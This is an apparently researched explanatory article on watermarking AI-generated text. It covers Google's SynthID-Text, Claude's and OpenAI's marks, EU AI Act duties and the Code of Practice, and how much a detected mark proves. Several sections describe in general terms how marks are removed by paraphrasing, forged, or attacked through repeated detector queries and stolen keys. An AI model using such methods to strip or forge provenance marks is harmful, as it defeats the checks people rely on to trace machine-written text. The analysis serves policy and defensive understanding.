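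The extra rounds also make the score steadier. A 200-token text yields 6,000 values, so the score of an unmarked text has a standard deviation of about 0.0065. A text scoring 0.53 would be more than four and a half standard deviations above chance. Google's experiments mostly used a more elaborate score, learned from examples of marked and unmarked text. The detector can also return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

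To prevent repetitive loops, the software also draws the next token normally when the same four tokens come up a second time in an answer. In most of the experiments, it cleared its list of used four-token sequences after every answer, so a common phrase could still produce the repetition across answers that stealing attacks rely on.

### Twenty million answers

Before marking all of Gemini's text, Google sent a random share of live queries to a marked version of the model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 20 million responses. The marked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Most people never rate an answer, so the comparison presumably uses far fewer than 20 million ratings. In a smaller study, raters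 compared marked and unmarked answers that Gemma 7B, an open Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. They found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

This is good evidence that the mark doesn't make Gemini's answers noticeably worse. The published evidence on detection comes from much smaller models, with two to seven billion parameters. For texts of the same length, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's rule when the model had few plausible words to choose from, and about equally easy when it had many. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger, more advanced models and models trained on human feedback tend to be more certain of their next word. The mark may therefore be harder to detect in text from the current Gemini models than it was in text from Gemma.

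Google made the code for SynthID's text watermark public in October 2024, as Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported. Researchers have since used it to watermark text from open models with their own keys, which made the laboratory attacks on SynthID possible. According to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), Google opened a verification portal in May 2025 and said a year later that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. That total excludes text, so it doesn't show how much watermarked prose is in circulation.

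### Claude's mark

Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traces this version through Google's method to the 2022 scheme, which he regrets never publishing in a paper.

Press reports said marking began on 2 August 2026, when the European rules took effect. Anthropic was still writing about "future Claude models" on 14 August, so the mark probably reached users more gradually. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it can't yet reliably limit it to Europe. Neither the mark nor the key contains anything about the user, the organization or the conversation. A platform that finds Claude's mark on a hundred propaganda posts can tell that Claude probably helped with them, but it can't tell from the mark which account was behind them.

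By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For nearly all of them, the watermark also covers text generated through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

Output from six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the mark when a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings, top_k and top_p. Top_k limits the draw to the k likeliest tokens, and top_p limits it to the likeliest tokens that together reach a chosen probability. Low values of any of the three settings leave the model with less choice, which weakens any watermark. But the published method still works at every temperature above zero, so the unreliability may have more to do with how Anthropic runs these older models. Whatever the cause, the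 absence of a mark is even weaker evidence for text from these six models than for text from the others.

How much of the watermark ends up in a document depends on what Claude did to the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could add an AI watermark to their press releases by having Claude clean up, translate or format them. This is right for translation, since Claude chooses every word. It is much less likely for light proofreading, where the signal is weak, as it is in factual text and code. Formatting alone should leave even less signal.

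Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will. It adds that whether the text is still AI-generated is then debatable. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another language model is still machine-written and no longer carries Claude's mark. An attacker also doesn't have to replace every word, since the trained paraphrasers removed watermarks in laboratory tests without doing so. Anthropic's support page lists heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation and mixing with other writing as reasons a mark may no longer be detectable.

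No one outside Anthropic knows exactly how much editing Claude's mark survives. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, an explainer from late August, notes that Anthropic had published neither its exact production settings nor any percentages for what remains after editing. The four-token window and the 30 rounds come from Google's experiments, and Anthropic may use other values.

The detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations, European civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output can apply to use it. A university can apply, but a student it accuses of using Claude can't apply as an individual. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people have no way to test for the mark.

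### OpenAI's change of course

In 2024 OpenAI confirmed that it had a working method for watermarking text but was not yet willing to release it, taking what a spokesperson called a "deliberate approach". According to BTW Media, OpenAI's two main reasons were that bad actors could get around the watermark and that it could disproportionately affect groups such as people who don't speak English. OpenAI worried that non-native speakers would stop using ChatGPT as a writing aid.

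The second reason concerns non-native writers who use the model, for whom OpenAI worried a detectable mark could carry a stigma. This is separate from a known fault of programs that guess from style whether a machine wrote something, which is that they may wrongly flag non-native writers more often than others. A watermark detector has no comparable reason to flag what these writers produce by themselves, since unmarked text matches the key only by chance, whoever wrote it.

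In June 2026 OpenAI welcomed the new European code of practice on marking AI content. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) listed measures for images but no mark for text. On 5 October, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced an OpenAI text watermark called textGrain, though it still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

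OpenAI's rollout is narrower than Anthropic's. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex was to carry the mark in the European Union within weeks. Developers anywhere can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector, which reports whether it finds OpenAI's mark and nothing about the user. OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false positives.

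Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published some detection rates. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were much lower in mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. Changing 25% of the words in a passage reduced detection to 17%.

A drop that steep would not be surprising if textGrain's rule depends on several preceding tokens. With a window of three, scattered changes to a quarter of the tokens would leave only about 32% (0.75⁴) of positions with both the token and the three before it unchanged. OpenAI also says textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including SynthID's, but gave no figures for the comparison.

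The detection rates also depend on a lenient threshold. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about ten of every thousand essays students wrote themselves. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, lowering that rate to 1 in 10,000 would cut detection from 95% to about 60% for the 400-token passages, and from 80% to about 29% for the 200-token passages. A school that wants to avoid false accusations would therefore miss most short AI-written answers, even unedited ones.

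Microsoft's Foundry service sells access to Claude, and the text Claude produces there carries Anthropic's mark. OpenAI is working with cloud partners on marks for its own models. Watermarking is harder to enforce on open models such as Meta's Llama and Mistral 7B, because users can leave the mark out.

Each company's detector recognizes only watermarks made with that company's key, so someone checking whether any of the big chatbots wrote a passage needs access to several detectors.

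### Removal tools without a test

Tools that promised to remove Claude's mark appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that one project on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than 4,500 stars, which are similar to likes, by 13 August. It also describes new websites and older services for evading AI detectors that had joined the market. By 19 August the project had more than 14,000 stars, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week, and some subscribers had canceled Claude over the mark.

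Many of the tools deleted hidden characters or file metadata, but Claude's text watermark uses neither. Such a tool returns plain text with the same words in the same order, so the watermark is as strong as before. Deleting metadata can remove the signed label that Anthropic attaches to images and other files, but that label is a separate system.

A tool has to change the words of a text to weaken its watermark. The most popular tool took about five hours to build, and its developer admitted in mid-August that its rewriting function didn't work yet. By 19 August the tool was also rewriting text, but this wasn't guaranteed to remove the watermark.

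Nobody outside Anthropic could check these claims, because the company had not yet released a detector. A user who pasted in an essay and got back a "clean" version could not tell whether the tool had removed the watermark, left it in place or processed a text that never had one. The last case may have been common, because Anthropic still described its watermarked models as future ones. Some developers also claimed that their tools handled OpenAI's watermarks, two months before OpenAI announced one for text.

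The laboratory results suggest which claims were plausible. A tool that has a capable language model reword every sentence would probably remove the mark from a short text, since paraphrasing did so in most tests of SynthID's method, but a tool that only swaps a few words might not. Researchers with access to Anthropic's private preview could now check whether a particular tool works, but ordinary users still can't. SC Media points out that strong demand for software nobody can verify is also an opportunity to spread malicious code.

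The developer of the most popular tool objects to the method, not to attribution itself. In an interview that Stanciuc quotes, the developer complained that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", because it marks text whether Claude wrote all of it or only helped edit it. The complaint is partly right. The signal varies with how much Claude wrote, but a strong score could come from a short answer Claude wrote entirely or a long report it edited heavily, and Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't distinguish writing from heavy editing.

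### No known forgeries

There appears to be no public record of anyone forging the text watermark of Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. The tools that appeared in August were built to remove watermarks, which fits Aaronson's expectation that most people who misuse a text model want to hide that they used one.

The lack of known forgeries is weak evidence that these marks are hard to forge. Someone imitating Claude's mark would need the detector to confirm that it had worked, and would have little reason to publish a success. The victim would need the detector to find the mark at all, and a good forgery would look genuine. Only the provider could test the text for traces of a stolen watermarking rule.

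Piggyback forgeries would be even harder to recognize unless somebody still has the original answer, because they look like any other answer that a user has lightly edited. An accuser may not need a forgery, since Claude's translation of an article that a person wrote carries a genuine watermark.

Forgers have also had little to gain so far, because a forged mark can deceive only people who check for it, and for now those are mainly the providers and the organizations they approve. Anthropic plans to give more people access to its detector. As schools and newsrooms start to rely on the results, forging a mark will become more worthwhile, and more people will have the means to notice a forgery.

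## What the law asks of text watermarks and what a mark can prove

European law now requires most providers of AI writing systems to mark their output, although no known watermark for plain text reliably resists both removal and forgery. The law accounts for this by requiring only what is technically feasible. Schools, platforms and courts must still decide how much a detected mark proves, which depends on how many people remove marks, how many forge them and how the result will be used.

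### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers providers, the companies and other bodies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. They must ensure that software can recognize the system's text, images, audio and video as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

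Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers added this grace period in an amending regulation that took effect only on 27 July. On the eve of the December deadline, Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, told French readers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to mark everything they produce.

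The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt translations, spelling and grammar corrections, source code and its comments, and very short outputs such as captions from the marking duty. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

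Watermarking can't match these distinctions closely. For example, Claude's translations carry a mark even though the Act doesn't require one. CREATe, a copyright research center at the University of Glasgow, reports complaints from small businesses and online communities that Anthropic's approach may go further than the Act requires.

The law also uses "robust" more broadly than most watermark researchers do. In the guidelines, a robust method must still distinguish a system's output from other content after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks. Forgery is one of those attacks, because it makes other content look like the system's output. A study for the European Commission (2026) instead put forgery under reliability, which it defined partly by how hard a mark is to learn and forge. Under either definition, a provider can't comply just by showing that its mark survives editing.

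The law requires as much resistance as is "technically feasible". According to the European Commission, a method is feasible if a provider could implement it with technology available now. The test doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, and the state of the art doesn't include research that is still experimental. Providers therefore don't have to adopt robust signatures that exist only in proofs, and probably don't have to adopt designs tested only on small models. They also don't have to defeat trained paraphrasers if no available mark can, but they must update their methods as the technology improves.

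The marking duty in Article 50(2) leaves a gap for open models. A company that builds a public chatbot on an open model has to mark the chatbot's text, but the duty doesn't cover someone who publishes only the model as an open-source component. A student who runs that model at home to reword a marked essay will rarely count as a provider, so the duty is unlikely to apply to the rewritten version.

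### What the Code of Practice adds for plain text

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out specific measures for meeting the duty. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. According to the Commission, about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance in another way, and the guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with those in the Code, so it is likely to influence them too.

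For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, the Code requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer or a paragraph on a website, can't carry metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though the mark may be less reliable near that length than in very long text.

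Two hundred tokens is about 150 words. According to the Code, current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, and the minimum is expected to fall. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, also defended the threshold on the grounds that watermarking reduces the quality of only very short texts, as reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The Code gives no detection rate for "basic". OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of unedited psychology passages of that length, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

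Signatories must offer a free detector, and it must normally be open to the public if the public may see the system's output. But because marks in free-form text are less reliable, a provider may limit access to its detector for such text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The restriction must end once better detectors become the state of the art. Anthropic's private preview and OpenAI's application process fit this exception.

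Signatories have to test their marks before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. The tests cover ordinary changes such as word substitution, lookalike letters, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. They also cover malicious removal, copying and modification. Signatories have to measure how well they can tell when someone has altered a mark to misrepresent where a text came from.

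The Code sets no minimum score for these tests. Until recognized benchmarks exist, providers use their own, and regulators can ask for the documentation. The Code contains no instruction for providers to publish their error rates. The Next Web (2026) complained in August that Anthropic had published none for Claude's watermark, although those rates determine how much weight a teacher or editor should give it.

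### Where the demands conflict

Under the Code, the single mark on free-form text should both survive word changes and reveal tampering, but one mark can't reliably do both. A provider could add a second, fragile mark, as Feng and colleagues did. The Code allows this but doesn't require it. Fitting both marks into a passage is hardest when it is not much longer than 200 tokens.

The rules on access are also hard to reconcile. The Code encourages providers to limit how often people can query a detector, because repeated queries can guide an attack. Another provision gives regulators, media, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". These are largely the same groups that may use a restricted text detector. This wording follows a rule about fees, so it may mean only that providers can't charge these groups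 for heavy use. Read literally, it would stop a provider from capping a university's queries even if someone was using a university account to forge marks. The provider could still verify users and suspend an account.

The Code also lets detectors report what proportion of a text is AI-generated and where the AI's changes are. That would help a teacher if only one paragraph of an essay was watermarked, but detailed results also make forgery much easier. The Code suggests giving different users different levels of detail, mainly to avoid confusing the public, and this would make attacks harder too.

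Privacy rules require providers to delete submitted texts immediately after checking them, apart from minimal records, such as traffic logs, that they need for security. This protects people who submit private documents, but makes it harder for providers to notice someone submitting many slight variants of one passage over several days. Adding noise to the scores would still work as a defense, because it doesn't require storing the text.

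If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognize text marked under the old system. This keeps older marks useful, but it also means a provider can't stop accepting a stolen key. The Code doesn't explain how to treat text that matches a key known to be stolen. The detector could report such a match separately, with the date of the theft, to warn users without discarding genuine old marks.

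By 2 February 2027, signatories also need a way for their detectors to work together. They can use a common method for sending a text to several detectors, build a shared detector, or add a public "signpost" that shows which company's detector to use. Checking a text with several detectors produces more false positives, as trying several keys does. Ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, would together flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

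A signpost would avoid most of those extra checks. But in plain text, it would probably have to use the same word choices as the watermark, leaving less room for the watermark itself. Everyone could read the signpost, and a forger might be able to copy it. The Code says these solutions must not weaken other watermarks and must include safeguards against misuse, but it leaves the design to the companies.

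The conflict will grow if the European Commission gets the detector it eventually wants, a standard tool that works across providers and ideally runs on a person's own device. With an ordinary watermark, running the detector on people's devices would expose the key to forgers, and publicly verifiable watermarks don't yet work reliably on texts as short as most chatbot answers. Goedecke, a software engineer, expects the law eventually to require free checks for every EU citizen. A provider could offer those checks through its own server, with yes-or-no answers and query limits, long before it could safely give everyone a local detector.

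### Plain text in Chinese and Californian law

China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text but rely mainly on visible labels. Where the labeling duty applies, providers must put a notice or symbol at the beginning, end or a suitable point within the text, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. A person can delete a visible notice from plain text in seconds, and copying the text out of its file doesn't copy the metadata.

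The Chinese measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. Article 50(2) places its duty on providers and contains no comparable ban for users. Signatories to the Code agree not to sell or promote removal tools, but this commitment doesn't bind developers who haven't signed. China also lets users request output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it. The provider must then keep records, including who received the output, for at least six months.

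California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer the public a free tool for checking such content. It doesn't cover plain text, so providers can comply without giving the public a text detector that attackers could query. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty began.

### Ten thousand essays

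Removal and forgery affect what a mark proves. Suppose, for example, that a school system collects 10,000 essays, of which an AI model with a watermark wrote 2,000. Students have removed the mark from half of those. The detector finds all 1,000 remaining marks and wrongly flags eight (0.1%) of the 8,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

The detector flags 1,008 essays, and AI wrote 99.2% of them. It finds no mark in the other 8,992, but AI wrote 1,000 of those, or 11%. In this example, a detected mark is therefore strong evidence of AI authorship, while the absence of one only lowers the probability from 20% to 11%.

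Now suppose someone forges marks on 20 of the human essays. The number of wrong positives rises from eight to 28, and their share of all positives from 0.8% to 2.7%. In general, the share of positives that are wrong is

(1 − π)(α + φ) / (πd + (1 − π)(α + φ))

where π is the share of essays AI wrote, d is the share of those that the detector catches, α is the false-positive rate and φ is the share of human essays with a forged mark.

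The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the second row of the table, AI wrote only 200 essays, and students again removed half of the marks. The third row returns to 2,000 AI essays but uses the 95% detection rate and 1% false positive rate that OpenAI published for 400-token psychology passages.

| Situation | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged by chance | Wrong positives | Wrong positives with 20 forged marks |
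|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 AI essays, 0.1% false positives | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 200 AI essays, 0.1% false positives | 100 | about 10 | 8.9% | 23% |
| 2,000 AI essays, 1% false positives | 950 | 80 | 7.8% | 9.5% |

A school with little cheating should therefore trust a positive result less than one with a lot, even if both use the same detector. The number of errors also grows with the number of texts. OpenAI raised this problem in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024). A false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 of a million human essays.

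Raising the detection threshold reduces chance errors but does little against well-made forgeries. If the false-positive rate in the first row fell to one in a million and the detector caught the same AI essays, about 2% of the positives would still be wrong because of the 20 forged marks.

Even a correct detection may not show cheating. Suppose 100 of the students who wrote their own essays wrote them in another language and had the model translate them. The translations would carry genuine marks. Even with no forgeries, about 108 of 1,108 positives, or 9.7%, would belong to students who had composed their own essays. Whether the 100 who used the model to translate broke a rule depends on the school's policy on translation.

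### What a detected mark can support

The case for watermarking is strongest when people use a chatbot's answer largely unchanged. Human readers can be very bad at spotting such text. The think tank CEPA, which opposes using watermarks to convict people of cheating, cites a University of Reading study in which researchers submitted AI-written answers to real assessments and 94% went undetected. In the invented example, the watermark catches half of the AI essays even though half of the users remove it. A watermark is also better evidence than an impression of style because, as Goedecke points out, a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark.

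Watermarks are most likely to miss the people who most want to hide their use of AI, while still catching honest users, as The Next Web points out. This is a serious objection if the penalty is severe, because a student who openly used AI to translate an essay may be accused while one who paraphrased an AI answer is not. A forged mark could also frame someone who never used the model. How serious these objections are depends on what the mark is used for.

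**Statistics.** Marks are well suited to estimating how much AI text is in a large collection, because the calculation can correct for average errors. If the detector's rates are known, the estimate is

share written by AI = (share flagged − α) / (d − α)

In the first example this gives (0.1008 − 0.001) / (0.5 − 0.001), or exactly 20%. But d is hard to estimate, because researchers seldom know how many people removed the mark. If they assumed that nobody had, their estimate would be about 10%, which is better treated as a minimum. The 20 forgeries would raise the corrected estimate only from 20% to 20.4%, so forgery does little harm here unless someone does it on a large scale.

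The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and use them to inform readers. EU law separately requires the largest platforms to address risks such as disinformation, and marks could help them find it. But many posts are shorter than 200 tokens and don't need a mark. Platforms also aren't on the Code's list of expert users of text detectors, although the list isn't exhaustive and the Code encourages providers to make detection available on platforms.

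A wrong label does less damage than a disciplinary finding, but it can still do harm. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, quoted in a Politico article that Uuk summarizes, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it. Someone could therefore forge a mark on a genuine report to reduce its audience. A label such as "may contain text processed by Claude" would be more accurate than "written by AI", and the platform should let the writer challenge it.

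A mark also doesn't show that a publisher broke the law. The Act requires organizations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper article that meets both conditions can carry a mark without needing a label.

A mark gives a teacher or employer a reason to ask questions. CREATe reports that Anthropic warns a detected mark "is not fully conclusive". CEPA argues that a mark shows only that AI was used on a text, not who did the thinking behind it. Before punishing a student, a school would need to know what its rules allowed and check drafts, notes or whether the student can explain the work. The AI Act doesn't provide those rules, since the Commission lists students using AI for homework as personal use, which is outside the Act's disclosure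 duties.

In the example, 20 forgeries among 8,000 human essays give honest students an average forgery risk of 0.25%. But a forger may target a particular student, whose risk could then be far higher. If an anonymous accuser supplied the text, the school should first compare it with the copy the student submitted.

In *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects that a watermark could become part of the evidence in a dispute over authorship, but says the mark wouldn't settle how much weight the court should give it. A reader commenting on *Is text watermarking a lost cause?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a result good enough to justify a threatening letter or enforce an internal rule may not be good enough for a court.

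One way to measure the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a detected mark is if AI wrote the text with how probable it is if a person did:

d / (α + φ)

Here φ is the probability that someone forged a mark on this particular text. Without forgeries, the first example gives a ratio of 0.5/0.001, or 500. Lowering the false-positive rate to one in a million would raise the ratio to 500,000 if the detector still caught half of the AI texts. But a one in a thousand chance of forgery would bring it back down to about 500. An expert who told the court only that a match happens by chance once in a million texts would greatly overstate the evidence.

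The court also has to combine the ratio with everything else it knows. If the probability of AI authorship was one in five based on the earlier evidence, a ratio of 500 makes AI authorship very likely, but if it was one in a thousand, the same ratio raises it to only about one in three.

The Code makes some of this evidence easier to check. On request, a user can download a digitally signed result that includes a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the submitted text. A court can use the hash to confirm that the detector examined the disputed text. A signed result can still be wrong, so the defense would still need the detector's error rates and a chance to have an independent expert test it. If the provider is a party to the case, a regulator or court-appointed expert should run the detector.

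### Logs and signed files

A provider could check a watermark result by searching its logs of what the model wrote. Unlike a watermark, a log works even when the model had no choice of words. The provider could find a list of prime numbers or a 50-token answer in its logs, although a match on such ordinary text might be a coincidence. It could also show that the bridge report had been altered, because the logged answer said "no cracks". The Code allows logging as an optional addition and says it may suit text, but doesn't accept it as a replacement for marking.

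Logs also face a trade-off between tolerating edits and resisting forgery. If the provider stores only a hash of each answer, the log reveals little about the text, but changing one word prevents a match. A search for similar passages can still find an edited answer, but it requires the provider to keep more of the text, and it will also match a forgery made by lightly altering a real answer. A user who rewrites everything may avoid a match under either method.

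A log can also make a student's essay look AI-generated, because someone could ask a model to repeat the essay and the log would record it all as output. A watermark is less vulnerable to this trick because a model has almost no choice of words when it copies. The prompt would show that the model was asked to copy, but the Code limits these logs to output to protect privacy. The time of the log entry might still help a student who could show an earlier draft.

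Logging poses a considerable privacy risk, because chatbot answers can contain medical, legal and personal information. Aaronson's objection that searches could reveal what other people had asked still applies. The Code therefore lets users control what a provider logs and how long it keeps the data, and it requires the provider to delete the data once it has served its purpose. People who want to hide their use of AI can presumably turn logging off. Entries also expire, so a missing entry can't prove that a mark is forged.

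Signed metadata is much harder to forge, because an attacker would need the provider's private key or a flaw in the cryptography. If the signature covers the text, it also protects against piggyback forgery. The Next Web reports that Claude's files carry signed metadata under C2PA, an open standard for recording where content came from.

The signature still doesn't show who composed the text, since a person may have written a report and asked the system only to turn it into a PDF. It can also reveal more than a watermark does, because the Code encourages providers to record the system's name, the company and the time of creation. A precise time could help link a document to a particular user's activity. Providers should leave out sensitive information, and if a user asks to include personal details, they should store those separately from the AI label.

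Signed metadata is easily lost when someone copies the words from a PDF into an email or a web form. The watermark remains because it is in the words themselves, but the recipient then has only the watermark's statistical evidence.
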